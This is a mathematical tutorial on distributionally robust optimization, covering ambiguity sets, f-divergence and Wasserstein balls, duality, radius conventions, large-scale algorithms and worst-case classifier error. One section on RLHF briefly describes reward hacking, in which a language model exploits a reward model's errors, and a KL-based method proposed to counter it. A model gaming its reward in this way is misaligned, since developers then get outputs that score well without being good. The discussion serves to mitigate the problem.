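# Distributionally robust optimization with Wasserstein and f-divergence balls: duality, choice of radius, and worst cases that leave the data distribution

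## Optimizing against a worst-case distribution

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to make decisions or train statistical models without knowing the exact probability distribution of the uncertain quantities. The decision-maker chooses a set of distributions that seem possible, then picks the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. The idea comes from inventory theory and operations research. Machine learning researchers adopted it later, since fitting a model to a finite sample is also a decision made without knowing the exact distribution. In much current work, the set contains every distribution within a given distance of the observed data, so the choice of distance measure matters a great deal.

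### Why the average over the data misleads

Training normally means empirical risk minimization (ERM). The loss of decision $x$ is $\ell(x,z)$ when the uncertain quantity is $z$. For example, $x$ might be the weights of a classifier and $z$ a labelled image, or $x$ an order for stock and $z$ the demand. Ideally, one would minimize the expected loss $E_P[\ell(x,Z)]$ under the distribution $P$ that generates the data. Since $P$ is unknown, ERM replaces it with the empirical distribution $\hat P_N$, which gives each of the $N$ observations weight $1/N$, and minimizes the average loss on the data.

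For a decision fixed in advance, that average is an unbiased estimate of the true expected loss. The trouble starts when the same data also select the decision. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short proof. The expectation of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the expectations, so if $\hat x$ is the ERM decision,

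$$E\Big[\min_x E_{\hat P_N}[\ell(x,Z)]\Big]\;\le\;\min_x E_P[\ell(x,Z)]\;\le\;E_P[\ell(\hat x,Z)].$$

The left side is the ERM decision's loss on its own data, averaged over possible samples, and the right side is its loss on fresh data. Suppose two decisions both have a true expected loss of 2, and one sample puts their losses at 1.7 and 2.2, while another puts them at 2.3 and 1.9. A decision-maker who picks the decision with the lower sample loss expects to lose 1.7 in the first case and 1.9 in the second, but the true expected loss is 2 both times. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and people in machine learning call it overfitting. More data narrow the gap but may be expensive or not exist yet, so the tutorial's remedy is to change the optimization problem.

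### The min-max problem

DRO replaces the single distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ and solves

$$\min_x\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\;E_P[\ell(x,Z)].$$

The worst case is written as a supremum because sometimes no distribution in the set attains the worst value. The problem can be viewed as a game in which the decision-maker commits to $x$ and an adversary, having seen $x$, picks the distribution. The order of moves matters because the worst-case distribution generally changes with the decision.

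Two older frameworks are extreme cases of this one. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and minimizes expected loss under it. Robust optimization uses no probabilities, only a set of possible outcomes, and minimizes the loss at the worst outcome. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the min-max problem becomes the stochastic program when $\mathcal P$ holds only the true distribution, and the robust one when $\mathcal P$ holds every distribution on the possible outcomes. The second case follows because the average loss cannot exceed the maximum, and an adversary free to choose any distribution can put all the probability on the worst outcome.

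The running example has four observations, 0, 1, 2 and 5, with loss equal to the value. It has no decision variable $x$, so only the adversary's problem remains, which is where most of the mathematics of DRO lies. The empirical mean is 2 and the variance (dividing by $N$) is 3.5. If values up to 10 are possible, robust optimization gives a worst-case loss of 10 whatever the observations were, while ERM gives 2. The choice of ambiguity set determines where the DRO answer falls between those two numbers.

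### From Scarf's newsvendor to distance balls

Herbert Scarf was arguably the first to solve a problem of this form, in 1958. A newsvendor buys $q$ papers at cost $c$ each, before knowing the demand, and sells what customers want at price $p$; leftovers are worthless. With a known demand distribution $F$, the best order is the quantile $F^{-1}(\eta)$, where $\eta = 1-c/p$ is the critical ratio. Scarf supposed that the newsvendor knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand, and maximized the smallest expected profit over all distributions on the nonnegative numbers with those two moments. The answer, which Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, set out in full, has a closed form:

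$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}\quad\text{if }\eta>\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2},\qquad q^*=0\ \text{ if }\eta\text{ is smaller.}$$

With $\mu=\sigma=50$, a price of 1 and a cost of 0.1, $\eta$ is 0.9 and the formula gives an order of about 117. In the worst distribution for that order, demand is 33⅓ with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1, so the guaranteed expected profit is 30. *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model* (Du, Han and Zuluaga, 2012) splits this kind of guarantee into two terms, which here are a profit of 45 on mean demand and a deduction of 15 for not knowing the rest of the distribution.

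Real demand hardly ever takes exactly two values, and critics have raised this objection ever since. Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye, who called such worst cases "often unrealistic" and worried that the resulting decision would do poorly in more likely scenarios. Whether it does depends partly on $\eta$. If demand is really exponential with mean 50 (and so standard deviation 50), the best order at $\eta=0.9$ is about 115, almost the same as Scarf's. At $\eta=0.99$ the best order is 230, while Scarf's is 296. Just below $\eta=0.5$, the best order is about 34 papers, while Scarf's is zero.

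So an odd-looking worst case does not show that the decision is bad. Das and colleagues emphasize that the newsvendor uses the order quantity, not the worst-case distribution. Scarf's order is also optimal in the ordinary newsvendor problem for one fixed demand distribution, a censored Student-t with two degrees of freedom. That distribution has infinite variance, which explains the large orders at high critical ratios and suggests that they might work well when real demand has heavy tails.

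Scarf's ambiguity set is a moment set, which contains every distribution with certain prescribed moments. Later authors, including Delage and Ye, extended the idea to many variables and to moments known only within bounds. Delage and Ye's name for the approach, distributionally robust optimization, is now standard. Moment sets have the weakness that very different distributions can share the same moments. A coin flip between 0.13 and 3.87 has mean 2 and variance 3.5, like the four observations, but resembles them in little else. A thousand more observations would give better estimates of the two moments but would not exclude the coin flip. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, call it a "curious assumption" that one should know some moments exactly and nothing else. In practice one usually has either repeated observations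 or none, and knowing a pair of moments exactly matches neither situation.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the next step, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, to Ben-Tal and coauthors in 2013 and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, who considered all distributions in a neighbourhood of a nominal distribution, typically the empirical one. Such a ball has a radius, unlike a moment set with exact moments. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) point out in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* that the modeller can use the radius to adjust how conservative the problem is. At radius zero the ball contains only the nominal distribution, so if that is the empirical distribution, the problem reduces to ERM.

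### Two ways to measure distance

An f-divergence compares two distributions point by point, through the ratio of their probabilities. Let the nominal distribution give point $i$ probability $\hat p_i$ and let another distribution $P$ give it $p_i$. Then

$$D_f(P,\hat P)=\sum_i \hat p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum and a ratio of densities replaces $p_i/\hat p_i$. Equal distributions have ratio 1 everywhere and so divergence zero.

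In the running example, shift the weights on 0, 1, 2 and 5 from a quarter each to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The ratios are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and the expected loss rises from 2 to 2.8. Three common choices of $f$ put this new distribution at the following distances from the nominal one:

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $t\log t-t+1$ | 0.106 |
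| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.2 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 0.2 |

Some papers put a factor of one half in front of the $\chi^2$ function, so a radius can be interpreted only when $f$ is specified. The formula does not include the locations of the points, so changing the observation 5 to 500 leaves every value in the table the same, even though the expected loss becomes much larger.

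The Wasserstein distance is all about location. Picture the nominal distribution as piles of earth, one at each observation, and the other distribution as the piles one wants to end up with. A coupling, or transport plan, specifies how much earth goes from each origin to each destination. Formally it is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of a pair $(Z,\hat Z)$ in which $Z$ on its own follows $P$ and $\hat Z$ on its own follows $\hat P$. Here is one coupling for the reweighting above:

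| From | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 5 | Old pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New pile | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 |

If the transport cost is mass times distance, this plan costs $0.15\cdot1+0.20\cdot1+0.15\cdot3=0.8$. No plan is cheaper, because the mean has to rise by 0.8 and moving a unit of mass by one unit of distance raises it by at most one. The Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge1$ is the cost of the cheapest plan when a move of length $d$ costs $d^p$, with a $p$-th root at the end:

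$$W_p(P,\hat P)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\,E_\gamma\big[d(Z,\hat Z)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the infimum runs over all couplings. Nothing obliges the earth to stop at an old observation. Carrying the pile at 5 out to 7 moves a quarter of the mass by 2, so $W_1=0.5$, while $W_2=1$ because the squared cost penalizes long moves more heavily. A KL or $\chi^2$ ball of any finite radius excludes that distribution, since the nominal one gives the point 7 no probability.

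Gao and Kleywegt use an image to show how differently KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ can rank the same candidate distributions. A poor device records a picture with reduced contrast, so blacks come out lighter and whites darker. The data are the histogram of gray levels in the recorded picture. In KL divergence, the true histogram is 5.05 from the recorded one, while the histogram of a very dark picture is only 2.33 away. Any KL ball around the recorded histogram that contains the true histogram therefore also contains the dark one. In $W_1$ the order reverses, with the true histogram at 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0. The example suits the Wasserstein distance because gray levels have a natural notion of closeness, which some kinds of data lack.

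### What the ball is meant to cover

The contrast example also differs from the optimizer's curse in its source of error, which the min-max formula does not show. The recorded histogram is wrong because the device distorts gray levels, so another million pixels from the same device would not correct it. A ball around the data can guard against this kind of error or against random error from a small sample, and its radius has a different meaning in each case.

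When the decision will face the same distribution that produced the data, the only problem is that the sample size $N$ is finite. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues accordingly interpret the radius as the largest estimation error against which one seeks protection. The radius should therefore shrink as observations accumulate. If it shrinks to zero while the nominal distribution converges to the true one, the robust problem converges to the ordinary stochastic program under the true distribution.

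If the distribution will differ once the decision is in use, because the instrument, the customers or the season has changed, the radius expresses a judgement about how far the distribution may move. It need not shrink as $N$ grows. A radius derived from a confidence statement about sampling gives no assurance against such a change, and with a large data set it may be far too small. The usual symbols, $\rho$ for the radius of an f-divergence ball and $\varepsilon$ for that of a Wasserstein ball, are the same whether the radius is meant to cover sampling error or a change in distribution, so the reader has to check which purpose a stated radius was chosen for.

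### Support, data manifold and adversarial examples

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that carries all of its probability. In the running example, the support of the empirical distribution is the four points 0, 1, 2 and 5, but the distribution they were drawn from could have a whole interval as its support.

The support of high-dimensional data is harder to picture. Photographs, for example, take up a tiny part of the space of pixel arrays, and almost any array chosen at random looks like static. Researchers often assume that such data lie near a data manifold, a low-dimensional and usually curved set. Slightly turning the subject's head or dimming the light moves a photograph along this set, whereas adding noise to the pixels moves it off.

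An adversarial example is a data point, such as a photograph, that someone has deliberately perturbed so that a model makes a wrong prediction. The perturbation can be too small for a person to notice. Training against such points is closely related to DRO with a Wasserstein ball. Critics of both object that the perturbed points may lie off the data manifold, where no real input would fall.

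## Divergence balls and their dual

In a KL or $\chi^2$ ball around the empirical distribution, the adversary can only change the weights of the observations, so the objection that worst-case points may lie off the data manifold does not apply.

### Why the adversary can only reweight

Suppose the adversary tries to put a small mass $p$ on a new value, say 7 in the running example. The nominal probability of 7 is zero, so the ratio of the two probabilities does not exist there. The usual convention takes the limit as the nominal probability shrinks to zero:

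$$\lim_{\hat p\to 0}\hat p\,f\!\left(\frac{p}{\hat p}\right)=p\cdot\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{f(t)}{t}.$$

For $\chi^2$ and KL, $f(t)/t$ grows without limit as $t \to \infty$, so the divergence is infinite if $P$ puts any mass at 7, where $\hat P$ has none. Every $P$ in a ball of finite radius is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to $\hat P$, meaning that every event with probability zero under $\hat P$ also has probability zero under $P$. This does not need to be assumed separately.

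For total variation, by contrast, $f(t)/t$ tends to one half, so placing mass where the data distribution has none adds only a finite amount to the divergence. Kuhn and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, therefore distinguish two balls. The standard ball contains every distribution on the possible outcomes within the radius, while the restricted ball also requires absolute continuity. Ben-Tal and coauthors introduced the restricted version in 2013, and much of the literature uses it. The two balls coincide for KL and $\chi^2$ but can differ greatly for total variation. In the running example, where values up to 10 are possible, an adversary with a radius of 0.1 does best in the restricted ball by shifting 0.1 of the mass from 0 to 5, which raises the mean from 2 to 2.5. In the standard ball, it shifts the same mass to 10, which raises the mean to 3. If values up to 1000 were possible, the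 mean would reach 102.

KL divergence with its arguments swapped also allows new atoms at finite divergence, but the adversary can then never remove an observation completely. Whether a worst case stays on the data depends on the growth of $f$ and on whether the author has imposed absolute continuity separately, so the divergence's name alone is not enough to tell.

When the adversary can only reweight the data, the worst-case expected loss cannot exceed the largest observed loss, which is 5 in the example, whereas robust optimization gives 10. If the data come from a continuous distribution, that distribution lies outside KL and $\chi^2$ balls of any radius around the sample. A statistical guarantee for such a ball therefore cannot rely on the ball containing the true distribution and must apply directly to the expected loss.

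### From N weights to two numbers

Write $\ell_i$ for the loss at observation $i$ and $r_i=Np_i$ for the ratio of its new weight to its old one. The adversary solves

$$\max_{r\ge0}\ \frac1N\sum_i r_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_i r_i=1,\qquad \frac1N\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho .$$

With a million observations there are a million unknowns. A Lagrangian replaces the two constraints with prices: a number $\eta$, of either sign, for the requirement that the weights sum to one, and a number $\lambda\ge0$ for the divergence. After collecting terms it is

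$$L(r,\lambda,\eta)=\eta+\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_i\big[r_i(\ell_i-\eta)-\lambda f(r_i)\big].$$

For any weights inside the ball, $L$ is at least the expected loss, because the $\eta$ terms cancel and the unused part of the divergence budget adds a nonnegative amount. Maximizing $L$ over all nonnegative ratios, including those that violate the constraints, therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case for every choice of $\lambda$ and $\eta$.

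This maximization is easy because each ratio appears only in its own bracket. The convex conjugate of $f$,

$$f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\},$$

is the largest amount by which a line of slope $s$ through the origin exceeds the graph of $f$. Taking $\lambda$ out of the bracket shows that the best value of term $i$ is $\lambda f^*((\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda)$. The remaining step is to choose the prices that make the bound as tight as possible:

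$$\sup_{P}\,E_P[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\left\{\eta+\lambda\rho+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right\}.$$

At $\lambda=0$, we define the last term as its limit. The argument so far proves only that the left side is at most the right side. Kuhn and colleagues prove equality, for general nominal distributions as well as empirical ones, when $\rho>0$, $f$ is continuous at 1 and the nominal expected loss is not $-\infty$. Under these conditions the nominal distribution lies strictly inside the ball, which provides the slack that convex duality needs.

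The dual has two scalar unknowns, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, regardless of the sample size. It also turns the min-max problem into a single minimization over $x$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, which is jointly convex if the loss is convex in $x$ (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016, *Statistics of Robust Optimization*). At the optimum, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius.

The formula as written applies to the restricted ball. The standard ball also requires $\eta+\lambda\lim_{t\to\infty} f(t)/t$ to be at least the largest loss over all possible outcomes. For KL and $\chi^2$ the limit is infinite, so this condition has no effect. For total variation the limit is finite, so the condition makes the dual depend on losses at outcomes absent from the data.

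### KL, chi-square and conditional value-at-risk

Specializing the dual takes only the conjugate of each $f$. The ratio that attains the supremum in the conjugate also gives the worst-case weights.

| Ball | $f^*(s)$ | Worst-case ratio $r_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $e^s-1$ | $e^{(\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda}$ |
| $\chi^2$, with $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ | $\max(1+s/2,\,0)^2-1$ | $\max\!\big(1+\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{2\lambda},\,0\big)$ |
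| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $\max(s,0)/\alpha$ | $1/\alpha$ above $\eta$, 0 below |

For KL one can solve for $\eta$ by hand. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\eta=\lambda\log\big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\big)$, and the dual becomes

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\right\}.$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, which is known as exponential tilting. In the running example with $\rho=0.07$, the best $\lambda$ is about 5.29, the weights on 0, 1, 2 and 5 are 0.160, 0.194, 0.234 and 0.412, and the worst-case mean is 2.72. No weight reaches zero while $\lambda$ is positive. A single extreme loss can dominate the result, because an exponential average is sensitive to its largest terms.

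For $\chi^2$ the weights rise linearly with the loss until they hit a floor at zero. With $\rho=0.14$, the dual optimum is $\eta=2$ and $\lambda=2.5$. The ratios are then 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1.6, so the weights are 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, and the worst-case mean is

$$0.20\cdot1+0.25\cdot2+0.40\cdot5=2.7.$$

The squared deviations of the ratios from 1 average to exactly 0.14, so the adversary's reweighting lies on the boundary of the ball. The dual objective at $\lambda=2.5$ is also 2.7, which confirms that no reweighting in the ball gives a larger value. A poor guess at the multiplier would still give a valid upper bound. For example, $\lambda=2$ gives 2.7175, which is only slightly too high.

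Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst $\alpha$ share of losses. It fits the same scheme if the adversary may give each observation any weight up to a cap. As Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it, the cap is $1/(\alpha N)$. The matching $f$ is zero for ratios between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond, so $\alpha$ does the work of the radius. Both $\rho$ and $\lambda$ drop out, and a single scalar remains:

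$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\right\}.$$

At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the cap in the example is 0.5. The adversary puts half the mass on 5 and half on 2, for a mean of 3.5, and any $\eta$ between 1 and 2 gives the same value in the dual. When $\alpha N$ is not a whole number, one observation gets a positive weight below the cap. At $\alpha=0.4$ the cap is 0.625, so the weights on 5 and 2 are 0.625 and 0.375, and the mean is 3.875.

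### When the worst case is the mean plus a standard deviation

The $\chi^2$ answer of 2.7 equals $2+\sqrt{0.14\times3.5}$, the mean plus the square root of the radius times the variance. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give a short proof. Let $u_i=p_i-1/N$ be the change in weight $i$, and let $\bar\ell$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance of the losses on the sample. The changes sum to zero, so the gain in expected loss is $\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the length of the vector $u$ times the length of the vector of centred losses. The radius limits the first to $\sqrt{\rho/N}$, and the second is $\sqrt{Ns^2}$. Hence

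$$\sup_P E_P[\ell]\ \le\ \bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho\,s^2}.$$

Equality requires changes proportional to the centred losses, that is, $Np_i=1+\sqrt{\rho/s^2}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$. The adversary can choose these weights only if none is negative. The formula is therefore exact if and only if

$$\sqrt{\rho/s^2}\,\big(\bar\ell-\min_i\ell_i\big)\le1.$$

The smallest loss in the sample determines the radius up to which the formula holds. In the example, this loss is 0, which is 2 below the mean, so the formula holds up to $\rho=0.875$, where the weight on 0 reaches zero and the worst-case mean is 3.75. Beyond that radius, the formula requires a negative weight on 0, which is not allowed, so it overstates the worst case. At $\rho=1.5$ it gives 4.29, while the true value is 4.26. At $\rho=3$ the adversary can put all the mass on 5, so the true worst case is 5, but the formula gives 5.24, more than any observed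 loss.

Outside the range where it is valid, the formula can penalize an improvement. If the smallest loss falls from 0 to −10 with $\rho$ still at 3, the formula rises from 5.24 to 9.34, because variance counts unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones, while the DRO value stays at 5. A method that minimized the mean plus a standard deviation might therefore reject a decision because it did too well on some observation, whereas DRO would not.

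The discrepancy is minor for small balls. Duchi and Namkoong bound it by $\rho M$ when the losses span a range of length $M$. If the radius shrinks like $1/N$, so does the bound, while the standard-deviation term shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt N$. For bounded losses whose variance is not too small, the formula is exact with probability approaching one exponentially fast in the sample size.

They value the result mainly for computation. Statisticians have long proposed minimizing average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, but that objective is generally not convex in the decision, even when the loss is. In their example, the loss is $|\theta-X|$ with $X$ uniform on $-2,-1,0,1,2$, and its standard deviation has several local minima in $\theta$. When the loss is convex, the worst case over a ball is a supremum of convex functions, so it is convex too. DRO thus provides nearly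 the same penalty in a form that standard solvers can minimize.

Most other smooth divergences lead to the same expansion. Duchi and colleagues prove it for every $f$ that is three times differentiable near 1 and scaled so that $f''(1)=2$, with a radius proportional to $1/N$. It holds because all the ratios in a small ball are near 1, where such an $f$ is close to $(t-1)^2$. KL in its usual form has $f''(1)=1$, so its radius has to be half as large for the same effect. This is why the KL ball of radius 0.07 gave 2.72, close to the 2.70 from the $\chi^2$ ball of radius 0.14. At a hundredth of those radii, both give 2.07. The choice between smooth divergences matters only when the ball is large enough to move the weights substantially. The expansion does not cover total variation, because its $f$ has a kink at 1.

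### The same ball under different radii

The factor of one half in front of $(t-1)^2$ is not the only difference in convention between papers, since some divide the radius by the sample size. The ball used above, with four observations and a worst-case mean of 2.7, has four different radii in four of the works already cited:

| Source | $\chi^2$ function | Constraint | Value of $\rho$ for this ball |
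|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | $(t-1)^2$ | $D\le\rho$ | 0.14 |
| Levy and colleagues | $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ | $D\le\rho$ | 0.07 |
| Duchi and Namkoong | $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ | $D\le\rho/N$ | 0.28 |
| Duchi and colleagues | $(t-1)^2$ | $D\le\rho/N$ | 0.56 |

The variance term is therefore $\sqrt{\rho s^2}$ in the first convention and $\sqrt{2\rho s^2/N}$ in Duchi and Namkoong's. With a million observations, a radius of 1 gives a much larger ball under the first convention than under the second.

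### Solving large problems

Ordinary training scales to large data sets because the gradient on a few random observations is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on all of them. For convex losses, getting within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, regardless of $N$. Under DRO, the weight of an observation depends on how its loss compares with all the others, so each step of the direct method computes all $N$ losses, finds the worst-case weights and takes a weighted gradient step. This requires on the order of $N/\epsilon^2$ evaluations in total.

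Because the dual is an average over observations, one can try stochastic gradient steps on $x$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) attributes this proposal to Ben-Tal and coauthors. It works for CVaR, whose dual has no $\lambda$, and for the penalized problem, which fixes $\lambda$ in advance and subtracts $\lambda D$ from the adversary's objective instead of imposing a radius. With a $\chi^2$ ball, however, $\lambda$ is a variable in a denominator, and an observation whose loss exceeds $\eta$ by 3 contributes $-9/(4\lambda^2)$ to the derivative in $\lambda$. This contribution is $-0.36$ at $\lambda=2.5$ but $-225$ at $\lambda=0.1$, so a single sample can move the iterates far from the solution. Levy and colleagues cite a report by Namkoong and Duchi that the method fails to converge in practice.

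Saddle-point methods keep the problem in its min-max form and alternate between a gradient step on the decision, which reduces the loss, and a step on the weights, which increases it. The weight steps usually use mirror descent, a gradient method adapted to the geometry of the set of distributions. The drawback is that there is one weight per observation. Namkoong and Duchi's version needs on the order of $(1+\rho N)/\epsilon^2$ evaluations, which is excellent when $\rho$ is about $1/N$ but no better than the direct method when $\rho$ is about 1. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Stochastic First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend the approach to problems with several expectation constraints. For $\chi^2$ sets, they update the weights with a bandit form of mirror descent and prove that the total number of iterations does not depend on the dimension of either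 the decision or the weights.

A simpler alternative is to draw a small random batch, find the worst-case weights within it, and take the corresponding gradient step. The resulting estimate is always biased downward because $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are chosen to minimize each batch's own dual, as in the optimizer's curse. In the running example, the worst half of a batch of two is the larger of the two losses. Its expected value is 3 when the batch is drawn with replacement, while the CVaR of the full data is 3.5. Levy and colleagues show that the bias falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for CVaR with batches of size $n$, and as fast as $1/(\lambda n)$ for the $\chi^2$ penalty.

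Multilevel Monte Carlo avoids most of the computation that large batches require. The algorithm computes a gradient on a small batch of size $n_0$, then picks a random level $J$, with each level half as likely as the one before, and draws a batch of size $2^Jn_0$. It subtracts the average of the gradients on the two halves of this batch from the gradient on the whole batch, which measures how much the estimate changes when the batch doubles. It divides this difference by the probability of the chosen level and adds the result to the starting gradient. The resulting estimate has the same expectation as the gradient on the largest batch. With $n_0=8$ and a largest batch of 1024, the algorithm draws about 64 observations on average.

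Levy and colleagues compare the orders of magnitude, leaving out constants and logarithms and using the $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ convention:

| Method | CVaR | $\chi^2$ ball | $\chi^2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data at every step | $N/\epsilon^2$ | $N/\epsilon^2$ | $N/\epsilon^2$ |
| Stochastic gradients on the dual | $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ | no bound | $1/(\lambda^2\epsilon^2)$ |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ | $\rho/\epsilon^3$ | $1/(\lambda\epsilon^2)$ |
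| Best any method can do | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ | at least $\rho/\epsilon^2$ | $1/(\lambda\epsilon^2)$ |

For the $\chi^2$ ball, the multilevel gradient estimate can have unbounded variance, so the algorithm instead searches over $\lambda$ and solves penalized problems, which introduces the extra factor of $1/\epsilon$.

The experiments by Levy and colleagues did not follow the theory closely. When they trained linear classifiers on images of digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the bias of plain mini-batches was negligible at batch sizes as small as 10. The multilevel estimator had no such bias, but its higher variance made it the worse choice. Their stochastic methods needed between 9 and 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than full-data methods. The guarantees all assume convex losses, so for deep neural networks the mini-batch method is a heuristic with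 some theoretical support.

### A KL penalty for uncertain rewards

The penalized KL problem has a recent use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train language models on people's preferences. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training will find and exploit the error, a failure known as reward hacking. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose to replace the single score $r$ with a distribution $p$ of plausible scores, for instance those of several separately trained reward models, and to let an adversary reweight it at a price:

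$$\tilde r=\inf_Q\big\{E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,p)\big\}=-\beta\log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the KL formula with loss $-r$ and the multiplier fixed at $\beta$. The adversary reweights the distribution towards low rewards by a factor proportional to $e^{-r/\beta}$. The discounted reward approaches the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum score when $\beta$ is very small. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the discounted reward is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The formula therefore connects three rules that practitioners had used as separate heuristics.

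The variance rule can overshoot here too. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1, giving a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64. At $\beta=1$ the exact discounted reward is 0.18 and the variance rule gives 0.28. At $\beta=0.1$ the exact value is −0.84, but the variance rule gives −2.6, far below the lowest score in the set. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles because they argue that five or ten scores are too few to estimate anything finer. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

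Their $\beta$ is also the coefficient that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. They use one number for both purposes for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two roles are distinct. A more basic condition is that the spread of the scores has to track the reward model's real errors. Absolute continuity applies to reward distributions as much as to data, so if all ten models score a bad response 1, the adversary has no lower score to reweight towards and the discounted reward is still 1.

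## What reweighting changes in a trained classifier

Classifiers are usually judged by their error rate, the share of inputs for which they predict the wrong category. Training against the worst reweighting of the data may not protect this rate when the distribution shifts. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error, except that classifiers with different ordinary errors can tie at a worst-case error of 100%.

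### Why the ranking stays the same

The error rate is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Since all wrong predictions have the same loss, the adversary gains nothing by giving them different weights. Replacing those weights with their average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, cannot increase the divergence. We can therefore assume one weight for all wrong predictions and another for all right ones, so the worst case depends on the classifier only through its error rate $e$.

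For a $\chi^2$ ball, the mean-plus-standard-deviation formula gives the worst case directly. The 0-1 loss has mean $e$ and variance $e(1-e)$, so the worst-case error rate is

$$e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}.$$

The formula is exact when it requires no negative weights, that is, when $e\le 1/(1+\rho)$. It equals 1 at $e=1/(1+\rho)$, and the worst case stays at 1 for any larger $e$ because the adversary can put all the weight on wrong predictions.

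It remains to check that the formula rises with $e$ until it reaches 1. Its derivative is

$$1+\frac{\sqrt\rho\,(1-2e)}{2\sqrt{e(1-e)}},$$

which is clearly positive for $e\le\tfrac12$. For larger $e$ in the permitted range, $\rho$ is less than $(1-e)/e$, which makes the derivative greater than $1/(2e)$.

With $\rho=0.25$, error rates of 10% and 20% become worst-case error rates of 25% and 40%, and any error rate of 80% or more becomes 100%. Hu and colleagues prove the same monotone relationship for f-divergence balls in general, both for the true distribution and for a finite sample. A developer who selects a regularization setting by its worst-case error rate will therefore choose the same setting as one who uses the ordinary error rate.

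### Training with a surrogate loss

Error rates are hard to minimize directly because a small change in a model's parameters usually doesn't change any predictions, so developers train on a surrogate such as the logistic loss, which varies smoothly with the model's score. The ranking theorem does not cover surrogates, so DRO can produce a different classifier than ERM does.

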